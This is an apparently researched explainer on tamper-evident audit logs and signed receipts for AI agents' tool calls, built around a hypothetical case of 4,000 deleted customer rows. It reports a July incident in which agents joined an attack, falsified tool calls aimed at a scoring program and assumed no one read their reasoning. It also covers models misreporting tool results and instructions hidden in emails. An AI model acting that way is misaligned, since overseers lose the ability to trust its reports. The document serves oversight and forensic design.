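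A log that forces all entries into one sequence can hide this uncertainty. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a single sequence, but their recorder can tag events that ran concurrently, so that readers don't mistake the order of recording for causal order. In *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposal to the internet standards body IETF, Sharif (2026) describes a log format that forbids branches. Each parallel path gets its own session, which the parent's log refers to.

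### Eight fields and the disputes that need them

Bindschaedler and colleagues' schema covers an action from the model's proposal to its effect. For each field, the right-hand column gives a dispute that nobody could settle from the record if that field were missing.

| Field | What it holds | Dispute that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Did the model ask for too much, or did other software widen the request? |
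| Policy evaluation | The guardrails that checked the call, their verdicts and the policy version | Was the rule on bulk deletions in force at 14:06, or did the operator add it later? |
| Human approval | The approver, the prompt on the screen and the time | Did the user agree to delete the accounts, or only to search for them? |
| Execution | The exact command sent to the tool | Did the tool server turn "more than a year ago" into the wrong date? |
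| Effects | The return value, the changed data or the error | Did this call remove all 4,000 rows, or were some already missing? |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent read, with hashes; earlier results it used; the environment, such as test or production | Did an instruction hidden in a customer's email lead to the deletion? |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software, tools, skills and packages | Was the datetidy package that the agent loaded the version the operator blames? |
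| Delegation provenance | The agent that made the request, a link to the entry in its log, and the authority it passed on | Did another company's agent ask for the deletion, and did it have the right to? |

The approval field should record the text of the prompt as well as the click. If the user saw only "Run clean-up?", her approval is weak evidence that she knew the action would affect 4,000 rows. Even a detailed prompt would not prove that she understood it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open problem to prove that a person understood and intended the specific effect of an action.

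The context field has a similar limit, because it shows what the agent had read but not what influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing for agents, calls for records to include the influences on a tool call's arguments. A recorder cannot observe these directly, so an investigator would have to infer them, for example from a deletion rule in an email that reappears word for word in the arguments.

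### The search test

Separate fields also make a record easier to search. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test on artificial logs with planted failures, lookups by field returned only relevant entries (a precision of 1.0), but each comparison had only one relevant event to find. A text search for "policy_eval" or "guardrail" returned 79 events, and only the guardrail's decision on the destructive command was relevant (a precision of 0.013). A text search for a particular delegation returned 13 events, again with one relevant (0.077).

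The comparison favours the fields. The researchers wrote the queries themselves, ran this test only once, and compared their schema with a plain log instead of an established audit system. The text search was also cruder than necessary, because it looked for any mention of a guardrail while the field lookup looked for a particular rule, "destructive_command_check". Searching the plain log for that rule's name might have worked just as well, if the log contained it. The researchers attribute part of the improvement to the search software.

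The result for delegations is more convincing, because the field lookup followed a link from the destructive action back to the event that caused it. Searching the text for "delegation" can't recover that link if the log doesn't contain it.

### What the schema leaves out

None of the eight fields names the model or holds the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The hash of the agent's software might cover a system prompt stored in the program's files, but not one that the operator changes through a settings page. If the operator had switched to a cheaper model the day before the deletion, the record might not show it. Sharif's format has an optional field for the model and recommends a hash of the agent's configuration at the start of each session. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) is stricter, requiring a record to identify the model, the version of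 each tool description, and the version of each control, such as the approval step, to show that a deployed agent is the one its operator documented.

The schema also has no field for memory. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and a note from last month ("accounts with the default date are dormant") could explain a deletion today. *From Agent Traces to Trust* therefore lists memory reads and writes among the things to record, along with rollbacks and repairs.

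*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a count of how many times each action ran. This count matters when a harness receives no answer from a payment service and tries again, because the service may have made two payments when the user approved only one. For agents that operate a screen like a person, the paper also includes a hash of the screenshot and the element the agent clicked.

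Another gap is the source of each field. Bindschaedler and colleagues identify the recorder of an event, but one event can combine the model's proposal, the harness's approval step and the database's result. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a separate component that signs agents' requests. The paper labels local actions, such as file edits, as reported by the agent's own software, because they need no credential and so never pass through the component. Labeling every field this way would show the retailer which parts of the record depend on trusting the operator.

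A single entry also causes a timing problem. Keita and Homan want the recorder to commit an entry before the action takes effect, but they do not explain how that entry can include the output, which nobody knows yet. Sharif uses two linked records, one for the decision to allow the action and one for the result, and requires both for certain actions of high-risk systems, such as changes to a database. The two records are easy to confuse. In Sharif's own example, a record marked as written before a tool call already gives the call's duration of 145 milliseconds.

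### A full record of the deletion

Suppose the deletion happened on 1 October 2026, and the model had included an option to skip customers with open orders. The harness was using an older description of the tool, which lacked that option, so it dropped it from the call. Combined after the event, the record of the call might look like this:

| Part | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Entry 9 of the session, after entry 8 | Gateway |
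| Agent | Top-level clean-up agent; no delegation | Harness |
| Model | Exact model version | Model company |
| Instructions | Hash of the system prompt; version of the tool description | Harness |
| Context | Hashes of the user's request and of earlier results; environment: production | Harness |
| **Proposed by the model** | delete_accounts; last login before 1 October 2025; skip open orders | Model company |
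| Policy | "Bulk deletion", version 12: ask a person. The harness reported an approval | Gateway |
| Approval | Basis: saved setting "read tables without asking". Prompt shown: none. Approver: none | Harness |
| **Sent by the harness** | delete_accounts; last login before 1 October 2025 | Gateway |
| Executed | SQL command to delete the matching rows; call_81, span c21e; ran once | Tool server |
| **Changed in the database** | 4,000 rows deleted at 14:05:58 (database clock); reference to an encrypted copy of the rows | Database provider |
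| Code | Hashes of the harness, the deletion tool and datetidy 2.3.1 | Harness; package server |

A log with a single "action" field would have hidden the missing option. Here, comparing the proposed and sent calls shows that the harness, not the model, exposed customers with open orders to the deletion. The approval row also contradicts the harness's earlier entry, "approved by user".

The July attack shows why these parts should come from different sources. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to falsify tool calls by replacing part of the system that executed them. If a harness filled in all three parts from the command it displayed, the record would repeat the false command three times. In the deleted-rows case, the database's own count would expose the mismatch.

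The record still doesn't mention the change to the login dates, which has its own entry at 14:03. The context field might not link the two, because the database selected the accounts to delete using its stored dates, which never passed through the model. To find the connection, an investigator would look for earlier entries that had changed the same table. If the effects field of the 14:03 entry contained the old dates, the retailer could also work out how many of the 4,000 accounts had really been inactive.

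### Should the record include the model's reasoning?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they propose a tool call. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this reasoning out of their schema. They argue that it varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a model company's contract may forbid logging it. Some companies also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the operator has no original text to record.

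Wijk and colleagues could hardly have done their investigation without it. They used it to work out why agents had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their "peers" and expected the research on cheating to be useful. The investigators also needed it to tell that the falsified tool calls were aimed at the scoring program, since a falsified call looks the same whatever its target.

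People disagree about what the record must contain largely because they need it to answer different questions. A retailer deciding who should pay for 4,000 deleted rows mainly needs the commands, the approval and the effect. An investigator who wants to know whether a model is likely to attack another system needs evidence about its aims, and the model's reasoning may be the best evidence available.

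Reasoning is also unreliable in ways that a row count is not, because a model can leave out what influenced it or give a false reason. The agents in July seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on it. If developers began to reward or punish models for what they write there, the models might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning, which would be much less useful to investigators.

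A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the reasoning, store it separately, and put only its hash in the entry. The operator could then hand over the reasoning when an investigation needs it, and the recipient could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. Sharif's format has an optional field for such a hash, but the hash is useless if nobody keeps the text.

### Why a hash can reveal private data

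A full record of a tool call may contain customers' names, passwords or medical details. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore separate the payload, the full content of an event, from a short event record with the tool's name, the time and a hash of the payload. The integrity checks use only the short records, so an operator can show that an event is part of the log without revealing its content. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes a similar design and gives an illustrative estimate of about half a megabyte for the short records of a thousand-entry run. The payloads take up more space, and if they are lost, the hashes prove only that something existed.

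A hash can also leak the data it is supposed to protect, because anyone can guess the content, hash the guess and compare. If an entry contains the hash of a six-digit customer number, an ordinary laptop can try all million possibilities in seconds. A yes-or-no answer takes at most two guesses. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse the hash of an action's content to recover the original. Nobody can calculate the content from the hash, but guessing can still reveal it. Sharif's example record accidentally shows this. Its placeholder hash for the agent's reasoning begins with the same 16 characters as the SHA-256 hash of the single character "1", so a reader can identify what was hashed.

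Long payloads with many unknown details are harder to guess, but someone who knows most of the content may be able to guess the rest. The retailer, for instance, could test which customers on its own list appear in another entry.

The usual remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, to the data before hashing. Anyone trying to guess the data would then also have to guess the salt, which is practically impossible. The operator stores the salt inside the encrypted payload, so an auditor to whom the payload is disclosed also receives the salt and can recompute the hash.

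### Erasing data without breaking the log

People can ask a company to erase their personal data, and EU law often requires the company to comply. If the operator simply deleted an entry from a hash chain, the next entry would no longer match. Sharif replaces the erased entry with a "tombstone" that contains the original hash and marks the break as one the checking program should accept. This preserves the link, but the hash no longer protects the tombstone's description of the deletion. The operator could remove the 14:03 entry and falsely describe this as a privacy request.

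If the payload is encrypted, the operator can erase it by destroying its key, without breaking the hash chain. The chain covers the short event record, and neither that record nor its hash changes. The ciphertext may remain on old backups, but nobody can read it. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that instead clears the encrypted content and leaves the rest of the row in place, which also keeps its hash chain intact.

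Key destruction works only if nobody can recreate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches called epochs, of 100 events in their standard set-up. They derive a key for each epoch from one master secret, and a key for each event from the epoch's key:

master secret → epoch key → event key

In an epoch of 100 events, the operator can give an auditor the keys to three events without letting the auditor read the other 97. But an auditor who obtained the epoch key, for example through a court order, could read all 100.

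The same derivation makes erasure difficult. The researchers point out that deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the epoch key exists, because anyone with the epoch key can recompute the event key. They therefore recommend destroying or replacing the epoch's key material. But that is not enough while the master secret exists, because anyone who has it can recompute the epoch key. To erase one customer's data, the operator would have to re-encrypt everything it wanted to keep and then destroy the master secret. A simpler design would generate an independent random key for each event and store those keys separately, where the operator can delete them one by one, including from backups.

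The hash remains after the key is deleted. Bindschaedler and colleagues compute it from the unencrypted payload, so someone could still recover a guessable payload by hashing guesses and comparing the results. A salt stored inside the payload would prevent this, because it would become unreadable along with the rest. The tool's name and the time of the call also remain, and together they may identify a person. The researchers say that whether this kind of erasure satisfies the EU's data protection law depends partly on whether the remaining data can be linked to a person.

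Erasure can also destroy evidence. If the operator deleted the key to the 14:03 entry's payload, an investigator could see that a shell command had run, but not which one. The retailer can protect itself by getting its own copies of the payload and key before the operator erases anything.

### One fixed encoding

Before software can hash a record, it has to turn the record into bytes, and there are many ways to do this. JSON, a common text format for structured data, allows both of these versions:

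`{"rows":4000,"table":"customers"}`

`{"table": "customers", "rows": 4000.0}`

Two records of a tool call that differ only in the order of their fields mean the same thing to most programs but have different hashes. An honest operator could therefore fail a check because a software update changed the field order, and a dishonest operator could blame a real alteration on formatting.

A record format must define one exact sequence of bytes for each record. Sharif requires the JCS standard and forbids any alternative. JCS fixes the order of JSON fields and the way to write numbers. Kodathala also uses JSON, and sorts the fields and removes spaces so that the user's software and the gateway compute their authentication codes from the same bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose CBOR, a binary format, with rules for the order of fields and the encoding of numbers.

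These rules do not remove every ambiguity, because CBOR stores text as it receives it. The "é" in a customer's name can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two versions look the same on screen but give different hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues mistakenly credit CBOR with solving this problem of equivalent Unicode characters.

Under JCS, two different values can also produce the same hash. JCS treats numbers as JavaScript does, with about 16 digits of precision, so the account number 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992. Someone could change one to the other in a log without affecting the hash. To prevent this, a record should store long identifiers as text.

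## How can later changes to a log be detected?

When a record format gives every entry one fixed sequence of bytes, software can link the entries in a hash chain, and changing an entry later causes a mismatch. Anyone who can rewrite the whole chain can remove the mismatch, so designers of audit logs also use keys that change over time, trees of hashes, and copies held by outsiders.

### A hash chain of four entries

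Suppose the operator's harness had recorded the change to the login dates along with the other three events. Each entry contains the previous entry's hash, and its own hash covers both that hash and the entry's content. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, the user asks the agent to clear inactive accounts | 0000 | a41c |
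| 2 | 14:03, the agent runs "fix_dates.py" | a41c | 9e07 |
| 3 | 14:05, the harness records an approval | 9e07 | 52bd |
| 4 | 14:06, the agent deletes 4,000 rows | 52bd | d83f |

The open-source Python package halo-record, which records agents' actions, works this way. Its first entry has no predecessor, so it uses 64 zeros in place of the previous hash.

If the operator later changes entry 2 to "the agent lists files", that entry's hash becomes, say, 6b12. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 9e07, so a checking program finds a mismatch. The operator could replace the hash in entry 3, but this would change entry 3's hash and move the mismatch to entry 4.

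Deleting the last entry leaves no mismatch, because nothing after entry 4 refers to d83f. Entries 1 to 3 still form a valid chain. In *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Gomes Marques (2026) explains that the links carry no sequence number. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the deletion, because a log numbered 1, 2, 3 also looks complete.

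The operator can also rewrite the whole chain. It removes entry 2, puts a41c into entry 3, and recomputes the last two hashes, which requires no secret key and takes well under a second. Brian Kuan, who wrote the halo-record software, says in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that an operator could delete the records of an embarrassing day and rebuild the chain without leaving an inconsistency. Kodathala concedes that someone with enough access could rewrite his gateway's entire log, and that only an outside copy of the latest hash would reveal the change.

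Signing each entry makes it harder for an intruder to change the log undetected, because the intruder would have to sign every later entry again. It doesn't stop an operator that holds the signing key.

### Keys that change over time

Some logs protect older entries from an intruder by regularly replacing the key and destroying the old one. Bellare and Yee described this property in 1997 as forward integrity, and Schneier and Kelsey published a logging system with the same aim in 1999.

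In a simple version, the logging machine and a trusted outside party start with the same secret key. The machine uses it to compute a message authentication code for entry 1. After each entry, the machine hashes the current key to get the next one, then deletes the old key. An intruder who arrives after entry 3 therefore finds only the key for entry 4, and cannot reverse the hash to recover the earlier keys. The intruder can compute all later keys and forge new entries, but cannot compute valid codes for changed versions of entries 1 to 3. The outside party still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check the whole log.

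Forward integrity would have helped investigators after the July attack, when they could not rule out that agents had altered old messages on the package server after taking control of its cluster. With changing keys, they could have checked whether messages from before the takeover were unchanged.

The method does not prevent false entries once an intruder has full control of the machine, a limit that Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt from Schneier and Kelsey. An intruder can also cut off the end of the log and stop logging. The remaining entries still pass the check, so the outside party has to notice that the log ended too early. The method requires the machine to destroy its old keys, including any copies in backups.

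For the retailer, the main problem is who holds the first key. If the operator kept a copy, it could derive every later key and produce a new log with valid codes. Changing the key over time therefore protects an honest operator's log from intruders, but it protects the retailer from the operator only if someone else holds the first key.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain is also inconvenient for showing a single entry to an outsider. To confirm that entry 2 belongs to a log of 1,024 entries, the retailer would need every later entry to recompute the chain up to the latest hash.

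A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. A program hashes all 1,024 entries, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. Repeating the pairing and hashing nine more times leaves a single hash, the root, which changes if any entry changes.

To prove that the root covers the deletion, the operator gives the retailer the entry and the neighbouring hash at each of the ten levels. The retailer hashes the entry, hashes the result together with the first neighbouring hash, and repeats this up the tree. If the final hash matches the root she already has, the entry is in the log and has not changed. The proof is ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes. For a log of about a million entries, it would need only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

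A Merkle tree can also support a short proof that a log has only grown. Suppose the retailer stored the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. If the log has only grown, the new root is the hash of the old root and a second hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The operator sends her the second hash, and she hashes it together with her old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Log sizes that don't split this evenly need a few more hashes.

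Bindschaedler and colleagues combine a chain and trees. Their recorder links individual events in a chain and builds a tree for every epoch of 100 events. It then links the epochs:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the root of the tree for epoch t, Rₜ₋₁ is the linked root of the previous epoch, H is the hash function, and ∥ joins the two values before hashing. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch's linked root still depends on the missing root.

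Their trees need a power of two entries, such as 8 or 16, so for other sizes the software repeats the last entry. A list of 99 events can then have the same root as a list of 100 in which the last event appears twice. In this design, the sequence number in each record distinguishes the two lists, but in a format without such numbers it could be unclear whether an agent made a payment once or twice.

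### Two versions of one log

Even a Merkle tree doesn't stop the operator from keeping two logs and showing them to different parties, which is called equivocation. The operator could show the retailer a version without the date change and give its own insurer the full version. Each version has correct links and its own valid root, so both pass every check described so far.

Neither the retailer nor the insurer could discover the two versions alone. They would have to compare roots for the same number of entries and see that the roots differed. If the operator had signed both roots, it could not easily blame someone else for either one.

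But the retailer and the insurer may not know of each other, and they may not think to compare roots until after the dispute begins. Anchoring solves this by putting the latest hash or root where both can find it and the operator cannot change it.

### Whom must the retailer trust?

All anchors store roughly the same few bytes. They differ mainly in whom the retailer has to trust.

| Anchor | Whom the retailer must trust | How it could fail |
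|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever sets up and runs the storage | The operator keeps a different version elsewhere |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and its protection of its key | The operator obtains timestamps for two versions |
| Public transparency log | The log's operator, or auditors who check it | The log itself shows people different versions |
| Independent witness | The witness to keep its records and report them honestly | The witness closes, loses the records or sides with the operator |
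| Blockchain | The network to stay available and not reverse old entries | The operator anchors two versions under different accounts |

Write-once storage helps the retailer little if the operator administers it. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes recording agents' actions outside the systems they run on, and notes that outsiders must still trust the operator if an append-only log is kept in the operator's own domain.

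A timestamping authority receives a hash of the log, but not the log itself, and returns a signed statement that it saw the hash at a certain time. According to Brömme, this proves only that the data existed no later than that time. A timestamp from 14:10 would show that the operator had not invented the log the next day, but not that the approval happened at 14:05. It also would not rule out a second version timestamped a minute later, because the authority doesn't publish a list of what it has signed.

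Gomes Marques requires every record to have a timestamp from such an authority or from OpenTimestamps, a system that places hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, and recommends using both. His draft allows up to seven days for an OpenTimestamps proof to be completed. It also permits timestamps from an authority run by the issuer of the records, so anyone relying on a timestamp should check who signed it.

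A transparency log is a public list of entries, usually in a Merkle tree, that anyone can inspect. Browser makers and website operators already use such logs for website certificates, and Sigstore's Rekor is one for software signatures. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out a general version called SCITT, which is now a proposed standard of the IETF. It works as follows:

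1. The issuer, in this case the operator, signs a statement. If the content is sensitive or large, the statement can contain only its hash.
2. The transparency service checks the signature and applies its published rules on what it accepts.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a signed proof that the log contains it.

SCITT calls this proof a receipt, though in writing about agents that word more often means the signed record of one tool call. The retailer can check the proof offline, but she has to trust the service's key. The proof alone doesn't show that the service gives everyone the same log. Auditors can check that by replaying the log and comparing it with proofs that other people have received. Birkholz and colleagues require services to support proofs that an entry is in the log, but not proofs that the log has only grown, which are optional. The issuer can register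 the same statement with several services so the retailer can choose one she trusts.

A transparency log is better than a plain timestamp at revealing that an operator has made two versions of a session's log. Anyone with access to the transparency log can see everything an issuer has registered, so a second root for the same session would be visible. This helps only if the operator registers both versions there under the same name.

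SCITT's examples come from the software supply chain, but its methods can be used for other kinds of statements. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) lists several drafts that use SCITT for agents' records. One adds sequence numbers and an independent custodian for the log. These drafts are proposals, and their appearance at the IETF does not mean the IETF has endorsed them.

An independent witness can be useful while doing much less. With halo-record, the witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If it had stored "4, d83f" at 14:10, the operator could not later present a log with three entries, or a rewritten one with four, without contradicting the witness's record. The witness learns how many entries there are but nothing else about what the agent did. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. Anyone can run a witness, but halo-record's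 page warns that customers have no reason to trust one run by the operator.

A blockchain replaces the single witness with a network of computers that agree on a shared list of transactions. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the operator keeps the log, and a small program on the blockchain stores each epoch's root, a link to the previous root, the time and the sender's account.

### Testing the layers

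Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer contributes by comparing five configurations, starting with plain text logging and adding one layer at a time. To test detection, they generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions: the last two events and eight others spread through the log. At each position they tried editing an event, deleting it, changing the order of events, and creating a fork, which is a second version of the log from that point on.

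| Configuration | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected | Median time per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs |
| + structured fields | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs |
| + hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs |
| + Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs |
| + blockchain anchor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs |

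The detection rate was 90% because the chain missed one of the ten positions tested, the final event, whose hash was not contained in any later event. If the researchers had picked positions at random from the 10,000, the chain would have missed a much smaller share. But a chain alone would not detect any changes made by the rewriting operator described above. The missed position shows that the test left the hashes in later events unchanged, which a careful intruder would not do.

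The Merkle layer detected changes to the final event because the recorder had already stored that event's hash when it closed the epoch. The log held 10,000 events in epochs of 100, so the last event completed an epoch. In a log of 10,050 events, the last 50 would have no finished tree unless the recorder closed the epoch early. An intruder who could also replace the stored hashes would get past this layer, and the researchers acknowledge that detecting a truncated log after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

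The fork test compared the second version's roots with the anchored roots of the original log. Every root differed, as expected for two different logs. The result confirms that the software works, but the test assumes that the true version was the one anchored. If an operator anchored the false version first, the blockchain record would match that version instead.

The software raised no false alarms and added little time. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) to record an event, compared with 20 for the plain log. One event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because it closed an epoch and the software had to prepare a signed blockchain transaction. A production system could do this in the background. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event, mostly because of the structured fields.

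All of these events came from a generator that imitates an agent's tool calls. The researchers also replayed five real runs of a coding agent and found a similar pattern of overhead, but those runs contained only 38 events in total and no approvals or delegations. They measured time and storage on one computer and ran the tampering test only once.

### The window before each anchor

An anchor protects only the entries already in the log when the anchor is made. Until the next anchor, an intruder or the operator can still rewrite newer entries and then anchor the altered version. If the operator anchored the log at 14:00 and 15:00, it would have had almost an hour after the deletion to remove the date change.

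Anchoring more often shortens this window but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the trade-off for 100,000 events at one event per second. They considered Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions more cheaply and then records them on Ethereum in batches.

| Events per anchor | Window | Cost on layer 2 | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
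| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $4.59 | $13,770 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

These prices are projections. The researchers measured the computation required for 100 anchors on a test network, then multiplied it by assumed fees and an assumed price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency. If layer 2 network fees were ten times higher, 100,000 events would cost $23 instead of $2.30, which would still be cheap for most companies.

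A window measured in events can also last much longer than the table suggests. The clean-up session in the deleted-rows case produced only a handful of entries. If the agent then sat idle until morning, an epoch of 100 events would stay open and the deletion would remain unanchored. A recorder should therefore also close an epoch after a fixed time. Gomes Marques recommends anchoring at least every 24 hours, and at least hourly for companies subject to certain incident-reporting rules. Brömme proposes deciding by risk, so that routine messages wait for the next batch but approvals, data transfers and privilege changes are anchored at once. Under that policy, the operator would have anchored the deletion within seconds or minutes.

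Outages also lengthen the window. Many layer 2 networks depend on a single computer to order transactions, although users can usually bypass it by going directly to the main blockchain. An operator might also delay an anchor on purpose and blame an outage. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an outsider check whether anchors arrive on schedule, so anchoring a log to a blockchain still requires some kind of witness.

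The order of anchors is also weak evidence of the order of events. Brömme explains that when several agents submit hashes at the same time, their order on the blockchain may depend on fees and network delays. To show that the date change came before the deletion, the retailer would need the links or sequence numbers inside the log.

### Does leaving out an action break the chain?

Some claims about hash chains are stronger than the mathematics supports. Asqav is a Python toolkit that signs agents' actions and links the records in a chain. Its author, Gomes Marques, said in Help Net Security's *Asqav*, "If someone tampers with an entry or tries to omit one, the chain breaks".

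This is true if someone removes an entry from the middle of a finished chain and cannot rebuild the rest. That can be realistic for Asqav's customers, because Asqav signs entries on its own servers and a customer could not re-sign the later ones without the company's help. The claim fails if someone removes the last entries. It also fails if the harness never made an entry for "fix_dates.py", because entry 3 would then have linked directly to entry 1.

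Gomes Marques has since called selective omission "invisible to chain integrity" himself, in his draft of August 2026. He cites a published test case in which a chain with a missing action passes verification, as it should under the format's rules. As a partial remedy, the draft requires the next record after a signing service outage to state how many actions went unsigned and between which times. This makes honest failures visible, but it relies on the issuer to report them. Asqav's package page has a short list of limits that leaves out omission and refers readers to the draft for the full list.

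Kuan was more direct from the start. A section of halo-record's page marked "read this part" explains that an operator can delete a bad day and rebuild the chain, or never write a record at all. The page then slightly overstates what the witness can do, presenting it as the answer and calling the result of its check a "completeness verdict". The witness would detect the deleted day if it had stored a hash after that day's entries and before the deletion, but it cannot detect an action that nobody recorded. In the example without an entry for the script, the witness would have stored "3" and the matching hash, and every later check would have succeeded. Finding such actions requires evidence from outside the log.

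### Are blockchains worth the trouble?

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the anchors they compare, only a blockchain needs no prior agreement between the parties. They say that with a timestamping authority or a transparency log, both sides must have agreed in advance whom to trust. This matters most in disputes between strangers. For example, Hugging Face had no reason before July 2026 to negotiate with OpenAI over who should witness the logs of OpenAI's agents.

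The difference is smaller than it sounds. A stranger can also decide after the event to trust a well-known timestamping authority, and its signature will be just as valid as if she had agreed to it beforehand. A blockchain requires some preparation too. The retailer has to know which account and which program on the blockchain belong to the operator's recorder. Otherwise, the operator could anchor two logs under two accounts and later point to the more convenient one. The researchers propose that the operator publish these details in a signed document, but somebody then has to keep a dated copy of it.

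The retailer and the operator have a contract, so they could use a simpler solution in which the operator signs each new root and sends it to the retailer. At one root an hour, the hashes would total 768 bytes a day, plus the signatures. If the operator later produced a different log, the retailer could show a judge the operator's signature on a root that didn't match. A timestamp from an outside authority would also protect the operator, for example if someone used its leaked signing key to sign a false root with an old date. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor.

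The experiment did not test any of these alternatives, so it shows that anchoring detects forks but not that the anchor has to be a blockchain. An independent witness that had stored the same roots would have exposed the same forks. Blockchain anchoring costs $2.30 per 100,000 events, which is probably too little to affect the choice. However, the operator would have to keep an account supplied with cryptocurrency and guard the account's key, and a public anchor after every 100 events would let competitors estimate how busy the operator's agents are.

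A blockchain makes most sense when nobody knows in advance who may need the evidence, or when each side would distrust any authority the other proposed. In most business relationships, two or three witnesses with no stake in the outcome would probably work as well.

An anchor reveals a change only when someone compares it with the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a scheme in which operators could leave a deposit on the blockchain for anyone who proves a mismatch. A company can get much of the benefit by having its auditor request a few log entries and their proofs each month and check them against the anchored roots.

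## Whose signature stops a party from denying an action?

An anchor can hold the operator to what it wrote in its log, but the log doesn't bind anyone else. The user can still deny approving the action, and the database provider can deny receiving the request. To hold a party to an action, an investigator needs evidence that only that party could have produced. Several recent designs put such evidence in a separate receipt for each tool call.

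### Codes made with a shared key

A message authentication code doesn't stop a sender from denying a message, because anyone who can check the code has the key and can also forge it. Kodathala's gateway has this limit because it shares a secret key with each user. Every message carries a code computed from the user's ID, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a one-time number. By default, the gateway rejects messages that fall outside a 300-second window or reuse a one-time number. Each tool call must include the ID of the user's latest verified message, so an attacker who plants instructions in an email can't pose as the user. But whoever runs the gateway could compute a valid code for a message the user never sent.

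### What a NABAOS receipt proves

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses the same kind of code to catch models that misreport or invent tool calls. In its system, NABAOS, the harness runs each tool call and creates a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some key facts and the time. The harness adds a code computed with a secret key, then gives the model the output and the receipt's ID, but not the key.

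The model writes its answer and labels each claim, for example as taken directly from a tool's output or inferred from it. A checking program then compares the claims with the receipts. If the agent in the deleted-rows case reported that it had "removed about 400 inactive accounts", the program would find 4,000 in the receipt and flag the claim.

The title refers to zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output. Basu considers them unsuitable for everyday agents because they take minutes per request and a model can run correctly but still give a false answer.

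Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 artificial answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained one of six kinds of planted error. NABAOS detected 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best alternative, a trained classifier, detected 68%. NABAOS found 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented web sources.

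These figures are slightly inconsistent. Each kind of error appears equally often, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, which is 87%. Basu also describes the check for invented calls as a simple lookup, but does not explain why it missed almost 6% of them. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be harder to detect than planted ones.

Basu calls the receipts unforgeable, and the model indeed cannot forge them. A valid receipt therefore proves to anyone who trusts the harness that the model did not invent the tool call. It does not prove to the retailer that the call happened, because the operator has the key and could create a receipt for a call that never took place.

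The code also protects less of the receipt than Basu claims. Basu says that changing the number of results would invalidate the code, but the printed formula leaves out both that number and the key facts. Someone without the key could therefore change 4,000 to 400 in a stored receipt without invalidating the code. The hash of the output would expose the change only if somebody had kept the output.

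### Six possible signers

With a public-key signature, the retailer can check a receipt without being able to forge one. The signature binds the holder of the private key, not the model, because the model produces text and a program around it does the signing. "The agent's signature" usually means one made with a key on the operator's machine. The operator could switch to another model or type the command by hand, and the signature would look the same.

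| Holder of the key | What its signature shows in the deleted-rows case | What the holder can still deny |
|---|---|---|
| Agent process | A program with this key requested the deletion | That the agent, and not an intruder or a planted instruction, caused the signing |
| Harness (operator) | The operator stated that the user had approved | That it knew the statement was false |
| Gateway (outside firm) | The call reached the gateway, which allowed it under version 12 of the rule | That the deletion ran, or that it saw the script at 14:03 |
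| Tool server (database provider) | The provider received the command and reported 4,000 deleted rows | That it knew who was using the credential |
| User | Her device approved the text it signed | That she was holding the device, or that it showed her that text |
| Model company | The model proposed the deletion and the option to skip open orders | That the call ran, or that the user's words in the context were genuine |

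An operator's signature is most useful as evidence against the operator. If the operator's harness signed "approved by user", the operator can't later deny making that claim, even if other records show that the approval came from a saved setting.

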